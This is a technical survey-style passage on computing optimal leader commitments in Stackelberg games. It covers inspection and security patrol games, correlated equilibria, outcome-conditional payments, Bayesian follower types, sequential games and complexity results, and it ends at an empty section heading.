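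In the inspection game, let $p$ be the probability of an audit. The follower gets 0 from complying and $-2p + (1-p) = 1 - 3p$ from violating.

1. For Comply, the leader maximises $-p$ subject to $0 \ge 1 - 3p$. The best choice is $p = 1/3$, which gives the leader $-1/3$.
2. For Violate, the leader maximises $-2p - 5(1-p) = 3p - 5$ subject to $1 - 3p \ge 0$. The best choice is again $p = 1/3$, but it gives the leader $-4$.

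The leader chooses the solution for Comply. It audits a third of the time, as often as in the Nash equilibrium, but the follower now always complies. In the Nash equilibrium the follower violates a quarter of the time, because the leader would stop auditing if violations were less frequent. A committed leader audits whether or not it is worthwhile at the time, so the audits continue even without violations.

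The leader can find the best pure action to commit to in one pass through the table, without a linear program. It finds the follower's best reply to each row and picks the row where that reply gives the leader the highest payoff. In the inspection game, Audit leads to compliance and a payoff of $-1$, while No audit leads to a violation and a payoff of $-5$, so Audit is the best pure commitment.

| | Audit rate | Violation rate | Leader gets | Follower gets |
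|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/4 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Best pure commitment | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Best mixed commitment | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

At an audit rate of exactly 1/3, the follower is indifferent between complying and violating, and the leader would get $-4$ if the follower violated. An audit rate of 0.35 makes complying strictly better for the follower and lowers the leader's payoff only from about $-0.33$ to $-0.35$.

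Doubling the penalty for a caught violation from 2 to 4 doesn't change the leader's payoff when the players choose simultaneously. If the leader can commit, it raises the payoff from $-1/3$ to $-1/5$, because the follower complies as long as $p \ge 1/5$ under the higher penalty.

### Why this is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's mixture must be a best response to the other's, so support enumeration has to guess which actions both players use. In the commitment problem, only the follower has to play a best response, and a single action is enough. With 20 actions per player, finding the best commitment takes 20 linear programs, one for each follower action, while support enumeration may have to try billions of guesses.

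Once the follower's action is fixed, the leader's payoff is also linear in the leader's probabilities. The leader's mixtures fall into regions, one for each follower action that is a best response to some mixture. In the inspection game, the regions are the audit rates from 0 to 1/3, where the follower violates, and those from 1/3 to 1, where it complies. Each region has flat sides, so a linear payoff reaches its maximum at a corner. The best commitment is therefore often on the border between two regions, where the follower is indifferent between two actions.

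### Correlated equilibrium

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the cells of the payoff table. A mediator draws a cell from it and privately recommends to each player their action in that cell, and neither player gains by disobeying. In the game where two people choose between the opera and the football, the mediator could toss a coin and send both to the opera or both to the football. Each then gets 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and neither gains by going to the other event alone.

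If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, the conditions are

$$\sum_j p_{ij} a_{ij} \ge \sum_j p_{ij} a_{kj} \text{ for all rows } i, k, \qquad \sum_i p_{ij} b_{ij} \ge \sum_i p_{ij} b_{ik} \text{ for all columns } j, k,$$

together with the requirement that the $p_{ij}$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The row player's conditions mean that after hearing "row $i$", no other row is better on average, given what the recommendation reveals about the column. Every condition is linear, so one linear program with $mn$ variables finds a correlated equilibrium. Adding an objective, such as the highest total payoff, gives the best one just as easily. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the two recommendations are independent.

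In the inspection game, write $p_{AC}$ for the probability of Audit and Comply, and so on, with $N$ for No audit and $V$ for Violate. The players obey if

$$p_{AC} \le 3p_{AV}, \quad 3p_{NV} \le p_{NC}, \quad p_{NC} \le 2p_{AC}, \quad 2p_{AV} \le p_{NV}.$$

Together these give $p_{AC} \le 3p_{AV} \le \tfrac{3}{2}p_{NV} \le \tfrac{1}{2}p_{NC} \le p_{AC}$. Both ends are $p_{AC}$, so every inequality is an equality. The only solution is $p_{AC} = 1/4$, $p_{AV} = 1/12$, $p_{NC} = 1/2$ and $p_{NV} = 1/6$, which is the Nash equilibrium again, so a mediator can't help here.

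### Dropping the leader's constraints

Now suppose the leader is the mediator. It commits to a distribution over cells, draws a cell from it, recommends the column to the follower and plays the row itself. This is commitment to a correlated strategy. Removing the leader's own conditions from the program above and maximising the leader's payoff gives the best such commitment. This follows from the argument that Conitzer and Korzhyk use to compare leading with correlated equilibrium.

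In the inspection game, the first two conditions apply to the leader. Without them, the program's solution is $p_{AC} = 1/3$ and $p_{NC} = 2/3$, so the follower always hears "comply" and the leader gets $-1/3$, the same as from the two separate programs.

The answers agree in every two-player game because, with one follower, correlation adds nothing to an ordinary mixed commitment. As in the earlier comparison with correlated equilibria, the leader does at least as well by always using its best recommendation and the mixture that goes with it. A recommendation that never changes gives the follower no information, so this is an ordinary mixed commitment.

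For a 50-by-50 table, the single program has 2,500 variables and 2,450 conditions to ensure that the follower obeys, while each of the 50 separate programs has only 50 variables. Conitzer and Korzhyk generated 50 games of this size from each of 16 families and solved them both ways with the commercial solver CPLEX. The single program was usually significantly faster, possibly because the solver can discard poor columns early when it has the whole problem at once. It was slower only on random zero-sum games. In preliminary tests on larger random games, the single program scaled less well, perhaps because it needs more memory.

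### Recommendations to several followers

The same idea works with two or more followers if the leader sends each one a private recommendation. The program has one variable for each combination of actions, with obedience conditions for every follower but none for the leader. It can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

With two followers, the leader can gain by sending recommendations. In an example from Conitzer and Korzhyk, the manager of a wildlife refuge goes to one of two open places, A or B. A lion chooses between A, B and a hiding place, and a photographer chooses between A, B and staying at home. The manager gets 2 for being where the lion is, 1 if the lion is at the other open place and 0 if it hides. The lion gets 0 if it meets a human and 1 otherwise. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for going out without finding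 it.

The manager's best plan is to toss a coin between A and B, tell the lion to go to the other place and tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion is safe, and the photographer does no better by going out, because he would find the lion only half the time at either place. The manager always gets 1. Without recommendations, the manager can get at most 1/2, because the lion comes out only to a place that the manager is certain to avoid, and if it went there more than half the time, the photographer would go there too.

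How often the best commitment uses informative recommendations depends on the game. In games with random payoffs and ten actions per player, it did so in 42 of 50 three-player games and 49 of 50 four-player games. In some other families of games, it never did.

The method requires a way to send private recommendations and a payoff table small enough to write out. With 30 players who have two actions each, the table has about a billion cells. If the followers receive no recommendations and settle on a Nash equilibrium among themselves, the leader's problem is NP-hard even with two followers.

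The same method works for a group of players who can commit jointly. The program leaves out the conditions for everyone in the group and maximises, for example, their total payoff.

### Committing to payments as well

Leaders often promise money as well as actions. For example, a company sets both policies and pay scales, and a government both regulates and subsidises an industry. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome.

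If the leader can also promise payments, each linear program needs only one more variable, the payment $P \ge 0$ that the follower receives for playing column $j$. The program then maximises $\sum_i x_i a_{ij} - P$, and $P$ is added to the follower's payoff from column $j$ in each best-response constraint. For a pure commitment, one pass through the table is again enough, because the payment needed for each cell is the follower's best payoff in that row minus its payoff in that cell.

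In the inspection game, a leader that audits with probability $p < 1/3$ can buy compliance with a payment of $1 - 3p$. Its payoff is then $-p - (1-3p) = 2p - 1$, which is highest at $p = 1/3$, where the payment is zero. Payments become useful only if auditing a complying follower costs more than 3. The leader then does best by never auditing and paying the follower 1 to comply.

In other games the leader needs both instruments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give this example:

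| | Right | Middle | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Top** | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |

The leader can get more than 0 only if the follower plays Left. If the leader plays Top with probability $p$, the follower gets $2 - 4p$ from Middle and $1 - p$ from Right, so the payment for Left must cover the larger of these. At $p = 0$ the payment is 2, which is all the leader would gain from Left. Playing Top with probability 1/3 makes Middle less attractive and lowers the payment to 2/3, so the leader's expected payoff is $2 - 3p - 2/3 = 1/3$. With payments alone or a strategy alone, the leader can't get more than 0.

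Sauerberg and Oesterheld also determine when payments make the problem hard:

| Situation, with payments | Leader commits to one action | Leader commits to a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| One follower with known payoffs | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| One follower with several possible payoff tables | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Leader will learn its own payoffs after committing | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Two followers who settle on a Nash equilibrium | NP-hard | NP-hard |
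| Two followers, one of whom commits before the other | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any number of followers, with private recommendations | Polynomial | Polynomial |

When the follower's payoffs are uncertain, payments make even the simplest case hard. Without payments, a leader committing to a single action could work out each possible follower's reply. With them, the problem includes pricing a shop's items for a customer who wants at most one and whose tastes are uncertain. Each of the follower's actions stands for buying an item, which gives the leader a large amount $Z$ and costs the follower $Z$ minus the item's value, so a payment of $Z - r$ amounts to a price of $r$. Raising one price may lead some customers to buy a cheaper item and others to buy nothing, so the leader can't set each price separately.

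This hardness result assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve every NP problem in time $2^{O(n^\delta)}$ for every $\delta > 0$, which is a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The algorithms that refuted ETH are much slower than these time bounds, so they don't affect the result.

A leader who will learn its own payoffs later has to commit to an action for each set of payoffs it might have. With 10 actions and 10 possible sets of payoffs, there are 10 billion plans, and finding the best one is NP-hard with or without payments. If the leader can randomize over actions, it can find the best commitment by solving one linear program for each follower action.

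### Paying to make advice credible

Sometimes the leader can commit to payments but not to an action. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies a sender who learns something that a receiver needs for a decision, like a seller who learns whether a product is defective. Before the sender learns the true state, either the sender or the receiver commits to pay the other player or a third party amounts that depend on that state and the receiver's action.

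When the receiver has two actions and commits to the payments, finding its best commitment takes linear time. In each state where the sender and receiver prefer different actions, the receiver checks whether it would gain more from changing the sender's advice than the sender would lose. It pays the sender for the changes that pass this test, then checks that its total payoff is higher than if it ignored the advice.

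Finding the sender's best commitment is NP-hard. The sender has to change its advice in enough states for the receiver to trust it, while giving up as little payoff as possible. In each state it must change its advice entirely or not at all, so choosing the states is a knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

The difficulty disappears if the sender can commit to a lottery over payment schemes and privately see which one it has drawn. Suppose a seller recommends products to a customer, and half of the products are defective. The seller gains 1 from a sale, and the customer gains 1 from a sound product and loses 2 on a defective one. Without a commitment, the seller would recommend everything, so the customer would buy nothing. If the seller promises to pay a third party 2 for every defective product it sells, it will recommend only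 sound ones and earn 0.5 per product on average.

Now suppose the penalty applies with probability one half, and only the seller knows whether it does. The seller always recommends sound products and recommends defective ones half the time. A recommended product is therefore sound with probability 2/3, and the customer breaks even by buying it. The seller earns 0.75 and never pays the penalty. If the customer could also see whether the penalty applied, the gain would disappear, because they would refuse to buy whenever it didn't.

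With $n$ states and two actions, the sender sorts the states by how much the receiver gains per unit that the sender gives up, and changes its advice in that order. At most one state needs a partial change, so an optimal lottery needs at most two schemes. This method takes $O(n \log n)$ time. There is also a polynomial-time method for any finite number of actions.

These payoffs are from the equilibrium that is best for the player who commits. In its worst equilibrium, a receiver gains nothing from promising payments. The seller in the example can still secure 0.5 in every equilibrium by offering a discount of 0.5 on every sale and promising penalties that make it want to sell whatever the product's quality.

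### Where correlated equilibria become hard

All the linear programs for correlated strategies need a list of every action, which is often too long to write out. Suppose two players each make one yes-or-no choice in each of ten rounds and see the other's choice after every round. Even if a player's plan depends only on the opponent's past choices, it must cover 1,023 situations, so there are about $10^{308}$ possible plans. Two results from autumn 2026 show that finding a correlated equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium when there is no short list of actions.

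*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* starts with a game in which two players each pick a point in a $d$-dimensional cube. The first player picks $x$ and wants it to be as close as possible to the second player's point $y$. The second player wants $y$ to be as close as possible to $f(x)$, where $f$ is a continuous function. In a Nash equilibrium, $x$ is a fixed point of $f$. In a correlated equilibrium, the points recommended to the first player form a *fixed set*, meaning that each point in the set is an average of values that $f$ takes on the set.

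A fixed set doesn't have to contain a fixed point. If $f$ turns a disc by a third of a full turn, the only fixed point is the centre, but any three equally spaced points on a circle around the centre form a fixed set, because $f$ moves each one to the next. The proof avoids this problem by using slowed-down copies of $f$, which move each point only part of the way towards its image. At half speed, the turning map pulls every point towards the centre, and the centre is the only fixed set left. For a general $f$, the proof uses many copies at different speeds and requires the same averaging weights to work for all of them. At some speed the points must then be close together and hardly move on average, so one of them is nearly a fixed point.

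Finding these correlated equilibria is PPAD-hard when the answer may list at most $d^C$ pairs of points, for any fixed $C$, and the permitted error is $d^{-c}$ for some $c$ that depends on $C$. The error has to be small relative to the length of the list, because applying $f$ about $1/\varepsilon$ times and listing the points along the way easily gives a fixed set with error $\varepsilon$. The paper also shows, without unproven assumptions, that any algorithm that only evaluates payoffs at chosen points needs a number of evaluations that grows almost exponentially with $d$.

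*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) studies game trees, where players move in turn and may not see every earlier move. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends a complete plan to each player before play begins. The paper shows that finding one is in PPAD for any number of players, provided that players never forget what they knew or did. For a tree with $N$ endings, its algorithm returns an equilibrium that uses at most $1 + N(N-1)$ combinations of plans, even though the number of possible plans may be exponential. Cheval, Horn and colleagues worked out the results interactively with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

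For two players, the problem is PPAD-complete if the list's length is limited to roughly the square of the tree's size. The proof adds a coin toss to an ordinary two-player game. On heads the players play the original game, and on tails they play a kind of matching pennies with $m$ labels instead of two sides. In equilibrium, each player's label must look completely random to the other, which requires $m^2$ equally likely pairs of labels. The limit doesn't allow the list to be much longer than that, so the players' recommendations for the original game have to be almost independent, which makes them an approximate Nash equilibrium. Whether the problem is still PPAD-hard without the limit is an open question.

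Finding a good equilibrium of a game tree is harder still. Florian Horn proved in 2026 that deciding whether some correlated equilibrium of this kind has a total payoff above a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists, whether or not P equals NP. Much of the difficulty goes away if the mediator reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches the decision it concerns. Finding an equilibrium with this kind of mediator takes polynomial time.

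## Many follower types, several followers, long games and patrols

Solving one linear program for each follower reply works when the leader faces a single follower, knows that follower's payoffs, decides once and can write out the whole payoff table. If any of these conditions fails, finding the best commitment usually becomes NP-hard, with some useful exceptions.

### A follower of unknown type

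In the inspection game, a firm loses 2 when the leader catches a violation. Suppose some firms are bold and lose only 0.25, and the leader can't tell which. If the leader audits with probability $p$, a bold firm gets $1 - 1.25p$ from violating, so it complies only if $p$ is at least 0.8. Auditing that often makes every firm comply and gives the leader −0.8. Auditing a third of the time makes only the ordinary firms comply, and the leader gets −1/3 from each of them and −4 from each bold firm. The leader does better with the lower rate if fewer than about 13% of firms are bold.

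The ordinary and bold firms are two *follower types*. Each type has its own payoff table, and the leader knows how likely each type is but not which one it faces. Game theorists call such games Bayesian. A leader with two actions can find the best commitment by testing the threshold at which each type changes its reply. With more actions, it may have to solve a separate linear program for every combination of replies. If each type has two replies, there are about a million combinations for 20 types and about a trillion for 40.

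Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, proved that even approximating it well is hard. Their proof uses the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. For a graph with $n$ vertices, they build a game with one leader action and one follower type per vertex, where all types are equally likely. Each type chooses between A and B, and the leader gets 1 if the type chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. The type for vertex $v$ has the following payoffs.

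- A pays $n$ if the leader plays $v$, and 0 otherwise.
- B pays 1, plus another $n^2$ if the leader plays a neighbour of $v$.

A type picks A only if the leader plays its vertex with probability at least $1/n$. But then B gives each neighbouring type a payoff of at least $1 + n$, which is more than A can give, so the neighbours pick B. The types that pick A therefore form an independent set. Conversely, if the leader plays the vertices of an independent set of size $k$ with equal probability, the type for each of these vertices gets $n/k$ from A and 1 from B, and picks A.

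In a chain of three vertices, the leader's best commitment is to play each end half the time. The two end types get 1.5 from A and 1 from B, so they choose A. The middle type gets 0 from A and 10 from B, so it chooses B, and the leader gets 2/3. In general, the best commitment gives the leader the size of the largest independent set divided by $n$. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an independent set within a factor $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the largest, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. Therefore, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a commitment within a factor $\tau^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best, where $\tau$ is the number of types.

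A crude method comes close to this limit. The leader solves the game separately for each type, evaluates each resulting commitment against all the types and keeps the best. If payoffs are never negative, this guarantees at least $1/\tau$ of the best possible payoff, which is only a tenth with ten types.

A leader who does not know how likely each type is might maximise its payoff against the worst one, but this is harder still. Letchford and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether the leader can get 1 against every type or must get 0 against some type, even if the follower has only four actions. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game in which the leader spreads its probability over the literals it sets to true. One type per variable punishes a leader who puts too much weight on the variable and its negation together, and one type per clause punishes a leader who neglects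 all of the clause's literals.

In practice, people solve these games with a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Paruchuri and colleagues published the best-known one, DOBSS, in 2008. Letchford and colleagues give a slightly simpler version. Let $a_{ij}$ be the leader's payoff, $b^\theta_{ij}$ the payoff of follower type $\theta$, $P_\theta$ the probability of that type and $x_i$ the leader's probability of playing row $i$. The program is

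$$\text{maximise } \sum_\theta P_\theta \sum_{i,j} q^\theta_{ij}\, a_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_j q^\theta_{ij} = x_i, \quad 0 \le q^\theta_{ij} \le z^\theta_j, \quad \sum_j z^\theta_j = 1, \quad \sum_i q^\theta_{ij}\,(b^\theta_{ij} - b^\theta_{ik}) \ge 0,$$

for every type $\theta$, row $i$ and pair of columns $j, k$. The $x_i$ must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Each $z^\theta_j$ is 0 or 1 and records whether type $\theta$ replies with column $j$. The first three conditions make $q^\theta_{ij}$ equal to $x_i$ in the chosen column and 0 in every other column. The last condition then requires the chosen column to be a best response for that type, and has no effect on the other columns.

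With 20 types and two replies each, this program has 40 yes-or-no variables, while the direct method requires solving about a million linear programs. A solver fixes some of the yes-or-no variables and lets the rest take fractional values. If the resulting optimum is worse than a solution it already has, it discards every combination that shares those fixed values. The solver may still need exponential time, but Paruchuri and colleagues showed their program was much faster than writing out a table with a column for every combination of replies.

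### Several followers and several leaders

With three or more players, it isn't obvious what leading means. Korzhyk points out that one player could commit while the others play a Nash equilibrium, but the others may have several equilibria to choose from and no fast way to find one. The players could instead commit one after another, but someone would have to decide the order.

Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti (2017), in *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers*, study the first arrangement. The leader has a *bilevel problem*, an optimisation problem whose constraints include the solution of another problem, here the followers' equilibrium. They show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the leader a payoff within even a polynomial factor of the best, whether the followers choose the equilibrium that is best for the leader or the one that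 is worst. This is also true if every player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games.

The proof reuses Conitzer and Sandholm's game from the section on the best Nash equilibrium. If a formula is satisfiable, that game has an equilibrium in which both players do well. Otherwise, its only equilibrium is nearly worthless to both. In the new game, the two followers play the earlier game, and the leader's payoff is exponentially small if they reach the nearly worthless equilibrium and large if they don't. The leader has only one action, so all of the difficulty is in predicting what the followers will do.

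In a variant, the leader can also take a safe action that gives every player a payoff of 1/4. If it takes the risky action instead, the followers play Conitzer and Sandholm's game, and the leader gets 0 if they fall back and 1 otherwise. The leader should take the risk exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so even deciding whether it can ignore one of its actions without lowering its payoff is NP-hard.

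Basilico and colleagues solved random games with one leader and two followers exactly for up to 9 actions per player, and up to 15 when payoffs were sums of two-player games. With more than 40 actions, they still found commitments within 35% of the best. These results assume that the followers choose the equilibrium the leader prefers. The leader can then solve a single problem, choosing the followers' strategies along with its own, as long as the followers' strategies form an equilibrium. This fails if the followers choose the equilibrium that is worst for the leader. A faster method that only searches for local improvements typically reached 10% to 20% of the best payoff in games with up to seven actions, even with 30 random starts.

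Several leaders may also compete with one another, each with its own followers. *When Nash meets Stackelberg* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2019) studies such games, using the example of governments that tax and cap their domestic energy producers while trading energy with one another. The players choose quantities subject to linear constraints instead of picking from a list of actions. Deciding whether the leaders have a pure-strategy equilibrium is hard for the complexity class $\Sigma_2^p$, even if there are two leaders with one follower each and every follower solves a linear program. If every player's choices are bounded and each leader has one follower, a mixed equilibrium always exists. If even one leader's choices are unbounded, deciding whether there is a mixed equilibrium is also $\Sigma_2^p$-hard.

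$\Sigma_2^p$ is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Its problems ask whether some object passes a quick check against every possible reply, whereas NP problems require only a single check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest of these problems, even for a computer that can solve any NP problem instantly. Carvalho and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Robert Jeroslow that each additional round of moves raises the difficulty by one level, even if everything in the game is linear.

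### Games with many moves

Many interactions have a sequence of decisions, and *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček, 2021) gives a small example. The follower can stop, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 1, or pass the move to the leader. The leader can then take 2 and leave the follower with nothing, or give the follower 2 and get nothing. Without commitment the leader would take the 2, so the follower stops and the leader gets 0. If the leader commits to choosing between the two options with a coin toss, passing gives the follower 1 on average, the same as stopping. The follower is then willing to pass, and the leader also gets 1 on average.

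If the players move in turn, see every earlier move and face no chance events, a leader can find its best commitment by working backwards. For each position, it records the payoff pairs it could bring about from there. Where the follower moves, the leader keeps only the pairs that give the follower at least as much as it could secure by moving elsewhere, where the leader has committed to punish it. In the example, the leader's last move can produce any mixture of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the follower can get 1 by moving elsewhere, so the best pair left for the leader is (1, 1). With one follower, this takes polynomial time if the game is a tree, meaning there is only one way to reach each position. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) shows that the problem becomes NP-hard if there are two followers and the leader can mix, if players can't see some of the earlier moves,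 or if there are chance events.

Chance can turn the leader's choice of commitment into a knapsack problem. Suppose chance picks one of several subgames with equal probability. In subgame $i$, the follower can stop, which gives the leader $v_i$ and the follower nothing, or pass to the leader. The leader can then give the follower $w_i$ or take 1 from the follower, and the leader gets nothing either way. If the leader's commitment gives the follower anything on average, the follower passes and the leader loses $v_i$. The leader therefore has to choose, in each subgame, between giving the full $w_i$ and giving nothing. Now let the follower decide at the start whether to play, with a guaranteed payoff if it refuses. The leader has to give away enough in total to make the follower play, while losing as little total $v_i$ as possible.

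The difficulty disappears if the leader can send signals. In any subgame, it can commit to take 1 if the follower passes against its advice and to give $w_i$ if the follower passes as advised, then toss a private coin and tell the follower to stop or to pass. The follower obeys both signals, and the leader can choose how often to send each, so it can give away any share of $w_i$ and lose payoff in proportion. Private lotteries removed the knapsack problem from Geffner's sender-receiver games in the same way. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) shows that a leader who can send signals can find its best commitment on any turn-taking game tree, with or without chance events, in time proportional to the number of decision points times the number of endings.

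They also prove that simultaneous moves within a tree make the problem NP-hard for a leader without signals, even without chance events, while a single linear program solves it for a leader with signals. In a turn-taking tree with chance events, a leader without signals can get within any $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff in time polynomial in the size of the tree and $1/\varepsilon$. The algorithm rounds the leader's payoffs to a grid. For each position and each rounded payoff, it computes the highest payoff the leader can give the follower while getting about that much itself.

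In many games, different sequences of moves lead to the same position. Twenty successive choices between two moves create about a million paths but may involve only a few dozen positions. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard if the leader must commit to one mixture of actions for each position, regardless of the path taken to it. The leader can't treat the paths separately, because its behaviour at one position affects the follower's incentives on every path that leads there. If the leader can use only pure actions, Bošanský and colleagues find the best commitment in polynomial time.

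Aradhye and colleagues show that memory makes the mixed problem easy too. If the leader's actions can depend on how the players reached a position, the path can carry a signal to the follower. The leader needs only a number of memory states proportional to the size of the game. Each state corresponds to a recommended move for the follower, and a special "red flag" state records that the follower has disobeyed, after which the leader punishes the follower for the rest of the game. The method also works in games that can return to earlier positions, because there is a best commitment under which play never visits a position more than twice. Chance events make the problem NP-hard again, even with memory.

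In a stochastic game, the players' actions determine their payoffs in the current state and the probabilities of moving to other states, and play may go on forever. Letchford finds that computing the best commitment is NP-hard in most reasonable versions, and gives an approximation algorithm for a leader who can send signals. In some of these games the ability to commit is worth arbitrarily more than the ability to correlate strategies, and in others the opposite is true. Aradhye and colleagues cite work on discounted stochastic games in which no finite memory is enough for the leader.

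Nash equilibria of turn-taking games are much easier to find. The players can work backwards from the last moves, choosing whatever is best for the player who moves and averaging over chance events. This takes polynomial time with or without chance events and with any number of players. In these games the best commitment can be harder to find than a Nash equilibrium, which is the opposite of the situation with payoff tables.

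### Followers who dislike risk

So far, every follower has cared only about its average payoff. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies players who also dislike uncertainty about conditions that neither side controls, such as the weather. One way to measure this is entropic utility. If the player's payoff is $g_k$ in state $k$, which has probability $p_k$, the player values the prospect at

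$$-\frac{1}{\theta} \ln \sum_k p_k e^{-\theta g_k},$$

where a larger $\theta$ means more dislike of risk.

Such a follower may strictly prefer to mix. Suppose a poacher can hunt in one of two places. The first has a payoff of 1 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one, the second has the reverse, and the two seasons are equally likely. If $\theta = 1$, choosing either place for certain is worth about 0.38. The model averages over the player's own randomising within each season, so choosing each place half the time gives 0.5 in both seasons and is worth 0.5. The leader can no longer solve a linear program for each reply in a finite list, because the best reply may be any mixture.

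Sinha proves that finding a commitment within some fixed $\varepsilon$ of the best is NP-hard. The proof starts from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The leader has one action for each vertex, and the probability it gives that action determines the vertex's group. The follower has two actions for each edge, one in each direction, and its best reply gives them a total weight nearly proportional to the difference between the leader's probabilities for the edge's two vertices. The leader gets more when the follower plays edge actions, so the size of the largest cut can be computed from the leader's best commitment. The leader's payoff doesn't depend on the state, so the hardness comes from the follower's attitude to risk. The problem stays hard even if the follower always has a unique best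 reply, so tie-breaking isn't the cause.

The constant in the proof is only about 1/40,000 of the payoff range, so the theorem doesn't rule out fast methods that are accurate enough for most purposes. In Sinha's tests, with a limit of one hour per game, a gradient method and an exact formulation did about equally well on small and medium games. Using data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, Sinha found that more risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more targets, and that a defender who allowed for this could do better than one who assumed risk-neutral players.

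### Patrols over many targets

In a security game, each player's payoff depends only on which target the attacker picks and whether the defender is guarding it. A defender can assign 10 guards to 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, too many to list in a payoff table.

The players' expected payoffs depend only on the *coverage probabilities*, each target's chance of having a guard. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, use one variable per pair of guard and target, or 1,000 in this example, for the probability that the guard is at that target. They solve one linear program for each target the attacker might choose, requiring that the probabilities for each guard, and for each target, add up to at most 1.

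The defender must then turn these probabilities into assignments. Suppose guard 1 should be at targets 1 and 2 half the time each, and guard 2 at targets 2 and 3 half the time each. If the guards choose independently, they will both go to target 2 a quarter of the time and leave it empty another quarter. The defender should instead toss one coin, and send the guards to targets 1 and 2 on heads and to targets 2 and 3 on tails. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann shows that such a plan exists for any table of probabilities of this kind, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one.

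The method can fail if a guard covers several targets in one trip. Let four targets be the corners of a square. One guard can patrol the top or the bottom side, and the other can patrol either diagonal. If each guard chooses between its two routes with equal probability, each corner's probabilities add up to 1, which suggests complete protection. But every side shares a corner with every diagonal, so the two guards never cover more than three corners at once. Korzhyk and colleagues worked out when the defender can still find its best commitment quickly:

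| Targets per trip | Identical guards | Guards who can do different trips |
|---|---|---|
| One | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Two | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When identical guards each cover a pair of targets, the algorithm uses the linear program with a variable for every possible assignment. Its dual has only one more variable than there are targets, but it has a constraint for every assignment. The solver starts with a few constraints, then repeatedly uses a matching algorithm to find the constraint that the current solution violates most and adds it, until none is violated. With three targets per trip, even deciding whether the guards can cover every target at once is NP-hard, because it means deciding whether some triples in a collection cover every target exactly once. If the guards differ in which trips they can make, the problem is NP-hard even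 when every trip pairs a target from one group with a target from another, as when an air marshal takes one flight out and another back.

The attacker may also have too many options to list, such as all the routes through a network. In zero-sum games, a fast way to compute each player's best response is often enough to find an equilibrium. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2019) shows that it isn't always enough to find the best commitment in general-sum games. In the paper's example, each player chooses a set of edges in a graph, no two of which share an endpoint. The follower wants its set to overlap with the leader's, and the leader wants its set to overlap with a relabelled version of the follower's. Both best responses are easy to compute, but approximating the best commitment within some constant factor is NP-hard. In another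 class of games, where the leader taxes the follower's choices and can offer rebates on packages of them, the leader can find the best commitment in polynomial time if it can quickly optimise a linear function over the follower's options.

### When a patrol plan is also a Nash strategy

In a large class of security games, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. Yin and colleagues proved in 2010 that this is true of the games that Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr studied. In these games, the attacker must choose a single target, and any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, so the defender can reduce the protection of one target without affecting the others. Some Nash strategies, however, are not Stackelberg strategies.

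Suppose one guard protects a bank and a shop. A thief gets 2 from the bank or 1 from the shop if it is unguarded, and nothing if the guard is there. The defender loses 4 in a bank robbery and 1 in a shop robbery. A defender who can commit should guard the bank with probability 2/3. The thief then expects 2/3 from either target. If the thief breaks ties in the defender's favor, he picks the shop, and the defender loses 2/3 on average. In the Nash equilibrium, the thief picks the bank a fifth of the time, which makes the defender indifferent between guarding the two targets. The defender still guards the bank with probability 2/3 but loses 0.8 on average.

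A game has the *interchange property* if players who each follow a different equilibrium still end up at an equilibrium, so they don't need to agree on one in advance. The opera and football game lacks it, because one player may go to the opera while the other goes to the football. Two-player zero-sum games have it, and Korzhyk proved that security games in which the attacker can strike several targets at once have it too. In the simplest of these security games, where each guard protects one target, Korzhyk finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time and proves that finding the best commitment is NP-hard.

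### Airports, flights and harbours

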